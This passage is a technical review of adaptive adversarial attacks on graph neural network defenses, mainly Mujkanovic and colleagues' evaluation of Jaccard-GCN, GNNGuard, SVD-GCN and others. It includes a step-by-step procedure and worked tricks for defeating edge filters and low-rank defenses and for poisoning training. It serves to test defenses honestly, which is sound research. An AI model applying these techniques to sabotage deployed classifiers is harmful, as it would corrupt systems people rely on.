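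Mujkanovic and colleagues generated the static attacks on a GCN with commonly used settings. For global attacks, they ran several algorithms against this GCN and transferred whichever worked best at each budget to the defenses, so their static test was probably somewhat harder than the usual one. For local attacks, they always transferred Nettack, while the adaptive attacks could use four algorithms, including brute force. Part of the gap in the local results may therefore come from better algorithms rather than from knowledge of the defense.

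### A procedure for adaptive attacks

The same paper sets out a procedure in six steps that others can follow when they test a new defense.

1. Work out what the defense does. A filter that deletes edges before training calls for a different attack from an extra loss term or a new kind of layer.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses. The attacker can try perturbations computed against a similar model, or an attack such as brute force that needs no gradient. Either may break a weak defense before anyone has to analyze it in detail.
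3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself, first the cheap FGA and then PGD. For poisoning, it is almost always better to take the gradient through the whole training process than to reuse a graph from an evasion attack, because training changes the model. Metattack does this and flips edges greedily. Mujkanovic and colleagues introduced Meta-PGD, which applies PGD to the same gradients and was often stronger.
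4. Repair the gradient if the defense blocks or distorts it. The attacker can adjust the settings to make the calculation stable, replace the troublesome part with a smooth approximation, or leave it out.
5. Replace cross-entropy with a better attack loss. Mujkanovic and colleagues mostly used the tanh margin or the probability margin, which is the lead of the true class measured in probabilities instead of raw scores.
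6. Tune the attack as carefully as one would tune a model. The number of steps, the learning rate and the optimizer all matter. Metattack, for instance, could become weaker with the popular optimizer Adam and stronger with plain gradient descent.

The changes in step 4 apply only to the search. The attacker must test the resulting graph on the complete defense, since a graph that fools the simplified model may not fool the complete one. In the earlier example with four papers, a search with the filter switched off would pick the edge to paper 3, which the complete defense deletes.

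Mujkanovic and colleagues also list recurring problems. Dividing by a tiny number can ruin a gradient, so they usually set a lower limit on the divisor. In some PGD attacks, they capped the gradient's size to keep the steps stable. They switched off parts of a defense that made optimization harder but added little robustness. They also switched off thresholds that delete edges, so that every edge had a gradient.

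Randomness in training complicated the poisoning attacks. When the researchers computed a perturbation for ProGNN with PGD and then retrained the model on the altered graph, the damage appeared only if training began from the same random seed. The perturbation had adapted to one trained model. They solved this by training several models from different seeds and choosing one at random for each PGD step, so that the perturbation had to work on all of them. Controlling the randomness inside the training loop sometimes helped Meta-PGD, because otherwise successive gradients come from differently trained models. When Meta-PGD stalled near its starting point, they started it from a graph that had already worked against another model.

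The effort needed to attack each defense varied widely. A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and about three days for SVD-GCN, while attacks on some other defenses needed a series of adjustments over a longer time. Much of this work carries over to new defenses, and Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defense should first make a reasonable effort to break it.

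### From many attacks to one score

No single attack is the strongest at every budget, so Mujkanovic and colleagues took the lowest model accuracy under any of their attacks at each budget and joined these points into a curve they call the envelope. The envelope cannot rise as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can reuse a smaller perturbation.

The next table is a made-up example for one defense on a graph where an MLP reaches 70% accuracy. All figures are accuracies in percent.

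| Budget (share of edges) | Static attack | Adaptive attack A | Adaptive attack B | Envelope of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 2% | 82 | 80 | 78 | 78 |
| 4% | 80 | 76 | 74 | 74 |
| 6% | 78 | 75 | 76 | 74 |
| 8% | 76 | 66 | 69 | 66 |

At a budget of 6%, both adaptive attacks were less effective than attack B was at 4%, so the envelope stays at 74. Between 6% and 8%, the envelope drops below the MLP's accuracy, and beyond that point it makes little sense to compare the GNNs' robustness.

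For global attacks, the score is the area between the envelope and the MLP's accuracy up to this crossing point. Mujkanovic and colleagues call it the relative area under the curve (RAUC):

$$\text{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the envelope at budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the MLP's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two meet. The result is then rescaled so that 0% corresponds to the MLP and 100% to perfect accuracy.

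In the example, connecting the points with straight lines gives a crossing point of $b_0=7\%$ and an area of 44 under the adaptive attacks. A perfect model would have an area of 30 × 8 = 240 over the budgets shown, so the RAUC is 18%. Under the static attack, the area is 80 and the RAUC is 33%. The adaptive RAUC is therefore 45% lower than the static one, although accuracy at a budget of 4% is only six points lower. Modest differences in accuracy can produce large differences in RAUC because the score counts only a GNN's accuracy gain over an MLP.

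Local attacks needed no such stopping point because they broke virtually every target within the largest budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore measured them by the ordinary area under the curve, which shows how quickly they broke the targets as the budget grew.

### Results

These area scores fell by 40% on average. This does not mean that accuracy fell by 40 percentage points or that attackers fooled the models on 40% more nodes. A static score that falls by 40% under adaptive attack was about two-thirds too high. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

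Results varied widely between defenses. The following table gives each defense's RAUC, in percent, under two sets of global attacks on Cora ML. Mujkanovic and colleagues built one set against the GCN and transferred it to each defense, and built the other against the defense itself. The transferred attacks in the table may differ slightly from those in the study's main static test, which used a GCN with common settings.

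| Model | Evasion, attack built for GCN | Evasion, adaptive | Poisoning, attack built for GCN | Poisoning, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 21 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 31 | 18 | 20 | 10 |
| SVD-GCN | 28 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| ProGNN | 27 | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| GRAND | 36 | 23 | 16 | 13 |
| GNNGuard | 39 | 15 | 26 | 10 |
| RGCN | 28 | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Soft Median | 40 | 29 | 18 | 12 |

All seven defenses look more robust than the GCN under attacks built for the GCN. This comparison is unfair because only the GCN faces an attack tailored to it. Almost any model that differs from a GCN would seem more robust in such a test.

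Adaptive attacks also change the ranking of the defenses. GNNGuard came second for evasion and first for poisoning under the transferred attacks, but fell to second-last under adaptive evasion attacks. GNNGuard, Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN all fell below the GCN. SVD-GCN did worst by far, with 9% accuracy on Cora ML when 5% of the edges were changed after training. This result raises the average drop, since most defenses lost between a fifth and a half of their score in the table.

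Across the global tests on both graphs, almost half of the defenses performed worse than the GCN, and most of the others performed about the same. GRAND and Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported.

The results also depended on the graph. GRAND was a good choice on Citeseer but less so on Cora ML, and local attacks were harder to defend against on Cora ML than on Citeseer. Most designers develop their defenses on these two graphs, so even the gains that survived adaptive attacks might not carry over to other graphs.

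More robust image classifiers are often less accurate on clean data. Mujkanovic and colleagues saw no such trade-off on Cora ML, where the models with higher clean accuracy also had higher RAUC, though they note that stronger defenses might still reveal one. RAUC also favors this result because its curve starts at the clean accuracy. If two models lose the same number of accuracy points at every budget, the one with higher clean accuracy gets the higher RAUC.

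### Limits of the experiment

Most of the defenses could not run on graphs much larger than Cora ML and Citeseer, and the study's only test on a larger graph was an adaptive attack on ogbn-arxiv. The attacks changed edges but not node features, which is the kind of attack most of the defenses were designed to withstand.

The study also left out the ten papers on robust training, a fifth of those it surveyed. Tramèr and colleagues had made the same choice for images, where adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs) had already withstood attacks better than other defenses. The value of adversarial training for graphs was still an open question.

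All the adaptive scores are upper bounds on true robustness, and later work has shown that stronger attacks can lower them. In 2025, Akhondzadeh and colleagues used a gradient-free search method to lower accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack.

Unequal effort is a bigger concern for the ranking. A defense with awkward gradients takes longer to attack, so it may rank above another only because the attacker stopped too early. The GCN is the easiest of the eight models to attack well, which suggests that comparing the defenses with it overstates their relative robustness, if anything. The result for Soft Median deserves extra caution because Geisler, Günnemann and Bojchevski had helped design it. They knew it well enough to attack it, but they also had an interest in its success. None of this changes the finding that a defense failed, because one damaging graph within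 the budget is enough to show that the model is not robust, however long the graph took to find.

### The perturbed graphs as a minimum test

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran global attacks on eight models under both evasion and poisoning, which gave 16 cases for comparing an adaptive attack with attacks built for the other seven models. On Cora ML, the adaptive attack was the strongest, or tied for strongest, in 15 of them. The exception was poisoning the plain GCN, where graphs built against ProGNN lowered the RAUC to 10%, compared with 12% for the attack built against the GCN itself. If 10% is taken as the baseline, SVD-GCN is the only defense in the table that does worse than the GCN under poisoning, but no other defense beats the GCN by more than three points.

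The graphs perturbed to attack ProGNN were generally effective for poisoning other models too, and they damaged GRAND and Soft Median as much as the attacks made for those models. Knowledge of the defense mattered much more for evasion. The best transferred attack left Soft Median with an RAUC of 40%, while the adaptive attack reduced it to 29%.

A single perturbation is unlikely to break every defense, because the models have different weak points. The strongest attacks on SVD-GCN tended to add edges to nodes with about 20 neighbors, while global attacks on the other models typically added edges to nodes with two or three. Edge deletions made up only 2% of the changes in local attacks on the GCN, compared with 14% for GNNGuard and 17% for Soft Median.

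Mujkanovic and colleagues released the perturbed graphs for others to use as what they call a unit test, a software engineering term for a quick check that code must pass. Someone with a new defense can test it on these graphs before designing an attack. If even one graph eliminates the gain in robustness, the defense has failed in the worst case and needs no further testing. If the defense passes, its designer still has to attack it directly.

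Passing this test can be misleading, as SVD-GCN shows. If it were a new defense and the collection contained only the graphs made for the other models, it would appear more robust than the GCN. In the global evasion tests on Cora ML, the most damaging set of those graphs would have left it with an RAUC of 25%, compared with the GCN's 21%. In the poisoning tests, it would have scored 14%, compared with the GCN's 10%. The attack made for SVD-GCN reduces both of SVD-GCN's scores to 2%.

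Some later papers nevertheless treat the released graphs as if they were the adaptive test. *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (2023) introduced CSGNN, a network designed to shrink the effect of changes to the graph as information passes through its layers. Its main experiments used Metattack, Nettack, random edges and the released graphs. CSGNN did better than the other models on the released graphs, but none of these experiments included an attack designed for CSGNN.

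The term "adaptive attack" is also now used more loosely. In *GPromptShield*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) studied prompts for GNNs, which are small learned changes to the input that adapt a pre-trained model to a new task. They used graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had made to defeat SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN, taken from a collection they put at 2,700 graphs. Song and colleagues call these adaptive attacks, but against their own method they are transfer attacks, because they were made to defeat other models.

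Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, came closer to what the 2022 study recommended. Their defense, GOOD-AT, trains several small networks to recognize the edges that a PGD attack adds, deletes every edge that any of them flags, and passes the rest to an ordinary GCN. Li, Chen and colleagues then attacked GOOD-AT in two ways, one allowing only edges that the detectors miss and the other adding the detectors' output to the PGD loss as a penalty. Both attacks became so weak that they did little damage even to an undefended GCN.

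Li and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off because the most damaging edges are also the easiest to detect. This is plausible for GOOD-AT, where an edge that gets past the detectors can only do harm through the plain GCN behind them. It does not hold for every defense, since the evasion graphs that reduced SVD-GCN to an RAUC of 2% left the GCN at 51%. An attack can therefore defeat the model it was designed for and still do almost no harm to a GCN.

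## Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and SVD-GCN: defenses that filter edges

Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and SVD-GCN try to remove the attacker's edges, as the more recent GOOD-AT does, but they use fixed rules instead of trained detectors. All three looked strong in their designers' experiments but did worse than the undefended GCN in the global evasion tests that Mujkanovic and colleagues ran on Cora ML.

### Filtering on the habits of one attack

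Each filter targets a property that is common among the edges a known attack adds but rare among real edges. When the designers reran those attacks, the filters restored most of the lost accuracy.

The trouble is that the property describes the edges an attack prefers when it can use any edge it likes. That leaves open how much damage the other edges could do. If $E$ is the set of all possible flips, $S$ is the set of flips that pass the filter, and $D(e)$ is the damage that flip $e$ does to the model behind the filter, then the filter's benefit against a single flip is

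$$\max_{e\in E} D(e)-\max_{e\in S} D(e)$$

A filter can delete every edge that Nettack adds and still have a benefit close to zero if $S$ contains other edges that are nearly as harmful. The only way to find out is to run an adaptive attack that searches within $S$. In the earlier example with four papers, the filter raised the margin under attack from −0.48 to −0.07, but the model still misclassified the target paper.

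$S$ probably contains many harmful edges. A filter that blocked 99% of the 3.1 million pairs of nodes in Cora ML would leave 31,000, over 100 times as many as an attacker with a budget of 5% can flip. PR-BCD also succeeds on large graphs after examining only a small part of them, which suggests that harmful edges are not scarce.

### Jaccard-GCN

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019), Wu, Wang and colleagues first used Nettack to change the edges of a single node in Cora-ML, the one that a GCN classified correctly with the highest confidence. A GCN trained on the altered graph misclassified the node with a confidence of 0.998. Wu and colleagues then let training adjust the weight of every edge, and the new model classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912. It had learned low weights for most of the edges that joined the node to papers with no words in common with it,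 and Nettack had added all of those edges.

Wu and colleagues concluded that a simple rule could do the same job without any learning. They measured how similar two papers are by the Jaccard index, which is the number of words that both papers contain divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

$$J_{uv}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}$$

$M_{11}$ counts the words that papers $u$ and $v$ share, $M_{10}$ those that occur only in $u$, and $M_{01}$ those that occur only in $v$. Before training, Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge with a score of zero. The rest of the model is an ordinary GCN.

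Take a vocabulary of six words: gene, protein, cell, quantum, particle and energy. A biology paper $u$ and two physics papers $v$ and $w$ have the word vectors

$$u=(1,1,1,0,0,1),\qquad v=(0,0,0,1,1,1),\qquad w=(0,0,0,1,1,0)$$

Papers $u$ and $v$ share only the word "energy", so $J_{uv}=1/(2+3+1)\approx 0.17$. Papers $u$ and $w$ share no words, so $J_{uw}=0$. If an attacker joins $u$ to both $v$ and $w$, the filter deletes the edge to $w$ but keeps the edge to $v$, even though both edges link biology to physics.

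Wu and colleagues tested the defense with four attacks on 40 target nodes per dataset. On Cora-ML, the attacked GCN classified at most 2.5% of the targets correctly without the filter and between 60% and 77.5% with it, depending on the attack. On Citeseer, the filter raised the figure from at most 5% to between 77.5% and 82.5%. It changed accuracy on the clean graphs by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Because the filter helped against all four attacks, they called it "attack-independent". But none of the attacks took the filter into account, so the results show only that unrestricted attacks on a GCN tend to choose edges that the filter removes, not that an attacker has to choose them.

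Software soon made it routine to test defenses this way. The tutorial for *DeepRobust* (2020), a library of attacks and defenses, demonstrates Jaccard-GCN on a copy of Cora that Metattack has already altered. The test is static because the altered graph is the same whichever defense the user tries.

Adapting an attack to Jaccard-GCN takes little work because the filter depends only on node features, so an attacker who changes only edges can calculate in advance which node pairs it will block. Mujkanovic and colleagues restricted Nettack to pairs the filter allows and made the brute force attack skip blocked pairs to save time. Gradient attacks need no special treatment because the derivative for a blocked edge is correctly zero, since adding that edge would not affect the model.

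The restriction hindered the attacker very little. In the successful attacks on Jaccard-GCN, the changed node pairs belonged to the same class about as often as in attacks on the plain GCN. The filter therefore did not push the attacker toward edges within a class, which tend to do less harm. An edge passes the filter if its two papers share a single word, and papers from different fields often do.

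A stricter threshold would block more of these edges, but it would also delete real ones. Wu and colleagues describe a Nettack attack on node 200 of Cora-ML, which has three neighbors. Nettack added edges to two nodes that shared no words with node 200 and deleted its edge to node 1582, which the paper describes as similar. The Jaccard index of nodes 200 and 1582 was only 0.113, so a threshold high enough to block the edge between $u$ and $v$ in the example above, at 0.17, would also have deleted this real edge.

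### The cosine version on a large graph

The Jaccard index needs features that are either present or absent. The papers in ogbn-arxiv have numerical features instead, so Mujkanovic and colleagues built an equivalent defense, Cosine-GCN, which deletes edges between nodes with a low cosine similarity:

$$C_{uv}=\frac{x_u\cdot x_v}{\lVert x_u\rVert\,\lVert x_v\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the word vectors above, $C_{uv}=1/(2\sqrt3)\approx 0.29$ and $C_{uw}=0$.

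Mujkanovic and colleagues used the PR-BCD attack, with blocks of one million node pairs and 200 rounds of replacement, followed by 50 rounds on the best block. The attack could have examined at most 1.4% of the 14.3 billion possible edges. When they computed the perturbations on a GCN and transferred them to Cosine-GCN, Cosine-GCN appeared somewhat robust. When they ran PR-BCD on Cosine-GCN itself, its accuracy fell slightly below that of the GCN. They used a single random seed, so the small deficit could be due to chance, but Cosine-GCN no longer had the advantage it showed in the static test. Similarity filters can therefore fail on graphs other than small citation graphs with word features.

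### GNNGuard

Jaccard-GCN filters the graph once, before training. *GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) filters edges inside the network, in every layer. The first layer compares the nodes' features, and later layers compare the representations the network has computed so far, so an edge kept in one layer can be filtered out in the next. Zhang and Zitnik justified the filter by the same observation as Wu and colleagues, that the most damaging attacks join nodes with different features and labels.

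The public code differs from the paper in several ways. For example, it switches off a pruning rule that the paper describes as learned. Mujkanovic and colleagues followed the code, in which each layer first computes

$$S_{ij}=A_{ij}\,C_{ij}\,\mathbb{1}[C_{ij}\ge 0.1]$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two nodes' current representations, and the last factor is 1 if the similarity is at least 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The layer then turns these values into edge weights:

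1. It divides each node's values by their sum, so that its neighbors' weights add up to 1.
2. It gives the node itself a weight of $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of neighbors that passed the cutoff.
3. It replaces every nonzero weight $x$ by $e^x$.
4. It mixes the result with the weights from the previous layer, in a proportion that the network learns.

An ordinary GCN layer then normalizes these weights and uses them in place of the usual ones.

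Suppose a node has three neighbors, with similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05. The cutoff removes the third. The other two add up to 1, so step 1 leaves them at 0.9 and 0.1, and step 3 turns them into 2.46 and 1.11. The first neighbor is nine times as similar as the second but gets only 2.2 times the weight. Step 3 gives every surviving edge a weight between 1 and 2.72, so an edge that barely passes the cutoff still has considerable influence.

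In Zhang and Zitnik's experiments, direct Nettack attacks reduced a GCN's accuracy on the target nodes in Cora to 25.0%. Adding GNNGuard raised it to 70.5%, compared with 52.5% for Jaccard-GCN and 47.5% for SVD-GCN. In one example, Nettack added four fake citations between a paper about TreeP, a network architecture, and very dissimilar papers on artificial intelligence. An undefended GNN then classified the TreeP paper as an AI paper, but the same GNN with GNNGuard did not. An attacker who knew about GNNGuard would look for AI papers that resemble the TreeP paper.

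The next table gives accuracy on Cora, in percent, after they trained a GCN on graphs altered by Metattack.

| Edges changed | GCN | GCN with GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| 10% | 71.6 | 74.9 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 73.9 |
| 20% | 57.8 | 71.4 |
| 25% | 53.1 | 72.9 |

The defended model's accuracy rises as the attack budget grows from 20% to 25%. This may be noise, but it would also make sense if the extra flips were aimed at a different model. Accuracy could not rise with the budget under the strongest possible attack on GNNGuard.

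Zhang and Zitnik criticized SVD-GCN for being designed specifically against Nettack, but they tested their own defense, *GNNGuard* (2020), only against Nettack and Metattack. The paper's first NeurIPS reviewer called the lack of an adaptive attacker its main weakness and offered to raise the score if the defense withstood one.

### How the cutoff can hide the gradient

Mujkanovic and colleagues had to fix two problems before gradient attacks worked well on GNNGuard. One was the division in step 1. If all of a node's weights are tiny, a minute change in one of them can swing the rescaled weights, making the gradient huge. The code guards against this by replacing a sum below $10^{-6}$ with 1. They raised this limit to $10^{-2}$ during the attack.

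The other repair changed when the cutoff is applied. Suppose two unconnected nodes have a similarity of 0.5, and PGD tries an edge between them with a weight of 0.01. If a program multiplies the two numbers and then removes anything below 0.1, the product of 0.005 becomes zero and so does its gradient. PGD then has no gradient for increasing the weight, although a full edge between these nodes would pass the cutoff. If the program applies the cutoff to the similarity alone, as in the formula for $S_{ij}$ above, the derivative with respect to the edge weight is 0.5. Mujkanovic and colleagues departed from the public code by placing the cutoff where it preserves the gradient with respect to the adjacency matrix.

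GNNGuard's training treats the edge weights as constants and needs no gradient through them, so a defender might never notice a problem with that gradient. The version of GNNGuard in GRB, a library for benchmarking the robustness of graph models, converts the node features to plain numerical arrays before calculating their similarity, so the similarities carry no gradient. An attacker who runs standard PGD on this code may get a weak attack and wrongly conclude that the model is robust. Obfuscated gradients caused the same failure for image classifiers, and it can happen by accident.

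The successful attacks on GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features, presumably to get past the cosine weighting. Compared with attacks on the GCN, they more often joined nodes of the same class, so GNNGuard's filter did block some of the edges an attacker would otherwise have used. They also deleted edges more often, although most of their changes were still additions.

Deleting edges makes sense against a filter, because a filter can remove a suspicious edge but can't restore a missing one. The rescaling in step 1 may make deletion more effective. If a node has two neighbors with similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, their weights after step 1 are 0.67 and 0.33. If the attacker deletes the edge to the more similar neighbor, the other neighbor's weight rises to 1.

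GNNGuard did worse than the GCN in the global evasion tests even though its filter limited the attacker. Tuning may explain part of this, because Mujkanovic and colleagues found better settings for the GCN but could not improve substantially on GNNGuard's defaults. GNNGuard might do somewhat better with settings they did not try, but its large lead in the static test depended on attacks that ignored the filter.

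### SVD-GCN

SVD-GCN doesn't judge edges one at a time. It replaces the whole adjacency matrix with a simplified version, using the singular value decomposition (SVD). This writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$A=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

The singular value $\sigma_k$ measures the strength of pattern $k$, and the singular vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ give its shape. The low-rank approximation $\text{LRA}(A)$ keeps only the $r$ strongest patterns. No other matrix of rank $r$ comes closer to $A$ in total squared error. The strong patterns describe broad features of the graph, such as hubs and dense groups, while the weak ones describe fine detail. Researchers call the weak ones "high-frequency" or, confusingly, "high-rank". The approximation generally assigns a fractional weight to most pairs of nodes, and the GCN trains on the resulting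 weighted graph.

In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues compared the singular values of several graphs before and after Nettack, and found that mostly the small ones changed. They explained this by showing that if an attacker flips $n$ edges that all touch the same node, the largest singular value of the matrix of changes $\delta A$ is $\sqrt n$. Their attacks made $d+2$ flips around a target with $d$ neighbors, which gives $\sqrt6\approx2.45$ for a node with four neighbors. They argued that the rank-$r$ approximation should discard the attack if $\sqrt{d+2}$ is smaller than $\sigma_r$. At rank 10, they estimated that only 0.19% of the nodes in Cora-ML had too many neighbors for this protection to apply.

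The argument is incomplete because it compares only the sizes of the patterns. The approximation discards a weak change that is unrelated to the patterns it keeps, but a change that extends one of those patterns can survive however weak it is. The formula $\sqrt n$ also holds for any $n$ flips around one node, including $n$ genuine new citations of the same paper, so it applies to small local changes whether or not they do harm.

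At rank 10, the defense raised the share of Cora-ML targets classified correctly after a Nettack attack from 1% to 59%, but it lowered the share on the clean graph from 82% to 76%.

Entezari and colleagues also considered an attack that changes the strong patterns. Their LowBlow attack takes the changes that Nettack made, replaces some of the largest singular values and vectors of $\delta A$ with those of the clean graph, and adds the result to $A$. With the defense in place, this reduced the share of targets classified correctly on Cora-ML to 35%. They discounted the result because the altered graph failed a statistical test comparing its degree distribution with the original's, which they took to mean that a defender would notice the attack. When they allowed only edges that preserved the distribution, the changes again affected the small singular values, and they concluded that the defense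 works against unnoticeable attacks.

Failing this test is poor evidence that an attack is noticeable. At the threshold Entezari and colleagues used, it rejects 95% of pairs of samples from the same distribution. Requiring an attack to pass the test therefore limits the attacker strictly, but a defender can't use it to detect attacks because it would flag nearly every graph, attacked or not. LowBlow was also a poor adaptive attack. It produces a dense table of fractional values, which can't be created by adding and deleting edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that it still did less damage than their own attacks, which had to produce real graphs.

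### A substitute for the low-rank approximation

Attacking SVD-GCN directly is awkward. Plain Nettack wastes its budget on edges that the approximation removes, and the gradient through the SVD is unstable. For a symmetric matrix like $A$, the singular vectors are eigenvectors, up to sign, and the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. A small change $dA$ moves eigenvector $v_k$ by

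$$dv_k=\sum_{j\ne k}\frac{v_j^\top\, dA\; v_k}{\lambda_k-\lambda_j}\,v_j$$

When two eigenvalues are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and the gradient can explode.

Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided differentiating the SVD by approximating its effect on each new edge. They start from the projection matrix

$$P=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_kv_k^\top$$

built from the eigenvectors that the approximation keeps. Multiplying by $P$ removes everything outside the kept patterns, so $\text{LRA}(A)=AP$. If the attack hardly changes these eigenvectors, then

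$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A)\approx (A+\delta A)P=\text{LRA}(A)+\delta A\,P$$

A new edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ puts a 1 at position $j$ of row $i$. After the projection, the value at that position is $P_{jj}$. The same edge also puts a 1 at position $i$ of row $j$, where $P_{ii}$ remains. Mujkanovic and colleagues average the two values and ignore the traces that the projection leaves elsewhere in the rows:

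$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A)\approx\text{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W,\qquad W_{ij}=\frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2}$$

The symbol $\circ$ denotes elementwise multiplication. The attacker computes $\text{LRA}(A)$ and $W$ once, on the clean graph. After that, the gradient for each flip is the gradient of the GCN that follows the approximation, multiplied by the fixed $W_{ij}$.

(Mujkanovic and colleagues describe $A$ as positive semi-definite, which means that it has no negative eigenvalues. This is wrong for any graph with at least one edge and no self-loops, because the eigenvalues add up to zero. The method still works if one ranks the eigenvectors by the absolute value of their eigenvalues.)

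Consider a graph of six nodes, with a hub, four leaves that each have an edge to the hub, and one isolated node. The eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix are 2, −2 and four zeros, so a rank of 2 reproduces the graph exactly. With the hub first and the isolated node last, the two kept eigenvectors are

$$v_{1}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\right),\qquad v_{2}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,0\right)$$

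Each diagonal entry of $P$ is the sum of the squares of a node's entries in these vectors. That gives $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$ for the hub, $\tfrac18+\tfrac18=\tfrac14$ for each leaf and 0 for the isolated node. The table compares the resulting edge weights with those from a new rank-2 approximation.

| New edge | Weight in the substitute | Weight after an exact rank-2 approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Hub to isolated node | 0.5 | 1 |
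| Leaf to leaf | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Leaf to isolated node | 0.125 | 0.36 |

The exact approximation keeps the full weight of an edge from the hub to the isolated node, because the resulting graph, a hub with five leaves, still has rank 2. The substitute underestimates all three weights but ranks them correctly, even though one edge is a large change to such a small graph. It also misses weights that the exact approximation adds between other pairs of nodes. If the attacker joins the isolated node to one leaf, the exact approximation also links the isolated node to each of the other three leaves with a weight of 0.28. On real graphs, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the directions of the main eigenvectors stayed roughly the same under attack, as the method assumes.

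The weights also helped attacks that don't use gradients through the model. The brute force attack skipped every pair with a weight below 0.2. The diagonal of $P$ adds up to the rank, which was 50 in these experiments, so at most 250 of the 2,485 nodes in Cora ML can have a diagonal entry of 0.2 or more. Every remaining pair must include at least one of these nodes, which shortens the search considerably.

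For Nettack, Mujkanovic and colleagues added $\log W_{ij}$ to the score of each flip. Multiplying the score by the weight would fail for negative scores, because a small weight would make a bad flip look better. In the six-node example, the logarithm is −0.69 for the edge from the hub to the isolated node and −2.08 for the edge from a leaf to the isolated node. The leaf's edge would need a score at least 1.39 higher to be the better choice.

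### Hubs and the spectrum of the attacks

On Cora ML, Mujkanovic and colleagues reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% by changing 2.5% of the edges before training, and to 9% by changing 5% of them after training. Guessing at random among the seven classes would give about 14%. Even FGA, the one-step gradient attack that was weak against all the other defenses, worked against SVD-GCN.

The perturbations that did this joined nodes with many neighbors, which also tended to be central to the graph. The six-node example shows why such edges survive. The hub had the largest diagonal entry in $P$, so new edges to it got the largest weight. *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (2020) had already noted that high-degree nodes often dominate low-rank approximations. SVD-GCN thus removes much of the structure around low-degree nodes and is very sensitive to changes at the hubs.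 Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may explain why it failed so badly, though they did not test the explanation separately.

They also compared the singular values of the graphs before and after global attacks that changed 7.5% of the edges. Attacks on SVD-GCN changed the large singular values strongly, but changed the small ones less than attacks on the GCN did, as one would expect if the attacker is avoiding the filter. Some effective attacks on the undefended GCN also changed the large singular values. This is stronger evidence against the original theory, because it shows that an attack can do harm outside the high-frequency part of the spectrum even when there is no defense to avoid.

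Entezari and colleagues defended the low-rank approach by arguing that changes to the large singular values are easier to notice. But a defender usually has only the current graph. To recognize a suspicious spectrum, the defender would also need the clean graph or reliable knowledge of what its singular values should look like, and Mujkanovic and colleagues doubt that defenders have either in practice.

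The high-frequency explanation persisted after these results. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) starts from the observation that Nettack and Metattack increase the rank of the adjacency matrix and leave its strongest patterns unperturbed. That may describe those two attacks accurately, but neither was designed to evade a low-rank filter.

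## ProGNN, GRAND and RGCN: attacking the training process

Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and SVD-GCN filter edges by fixed rules, so an attacker can work out which edges they will keep. ProGNN and GRAND are harder to attack because much of the defense happens during training. ProGNN learns a cleaned copy of the graph along with the network's weights, and GRAND trains on randomly damaged copies of the data. RGCN changes the network's layers instead. To poison any of these three defenses, an attacker has to predict how the altered graph will affect training.

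### Why poisoning is harder than evasion

Every candidate graph leads to different weights, so the only sure way to learn the effect of a flip made before training is to train a new model. Doing this for each of the 3.1 million possible flips in Cora ML is infeasible.

A small example shows what an attacker misses by treating the weights as fixed. The example uses a one-layer GCN with a single weight $\theta$ and no nonlinearity, one labeled training paper, and one test paper. Both papers are about biology, have the feature value 1, and have no edges. The score for biology is $\theta h$, where $h$ is the average feature value over the node's neighborhood, and the score for physics is zero. Training starts at $\theta=0$ and takes two gradient steps of size 0.5 on the training paper's loss, $\tfrac12(\theta h-1)^2$. The weight goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, so the test paper has a margin of 0.75.

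Now the attacker joins the training paper to an unlabeled paper with the value −2. The training paper's average becomes $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot(-2)=-0.5$, and the same two steps take the weight to −0.25 and then to −0.47. The model misclassifies the test paper, even though the new edge is far from it. An evasion attacker would never choose this edge, because with fixed weights it has no effect on the test paper.

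Attackers can target the training process in two main ways. They can run an evasion attack on a model trained on the clean graph and transfer the result, hoping that it also spoils training, or they can differentiate through the training process. Xu and colleagues proposed a third method, which alternates between updating the weights and updating the graph, but Mujkanovic and colleagues report that it does even worse than transferring an evasion attack.

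### The gradient through two training steps

Gradient descent is a chain of simple formulas, so a program can write out all the steps and differentiate the whole chain with respect to the edges. The result is the meta-gradient. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights at step $t$, and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. Two steps of training are

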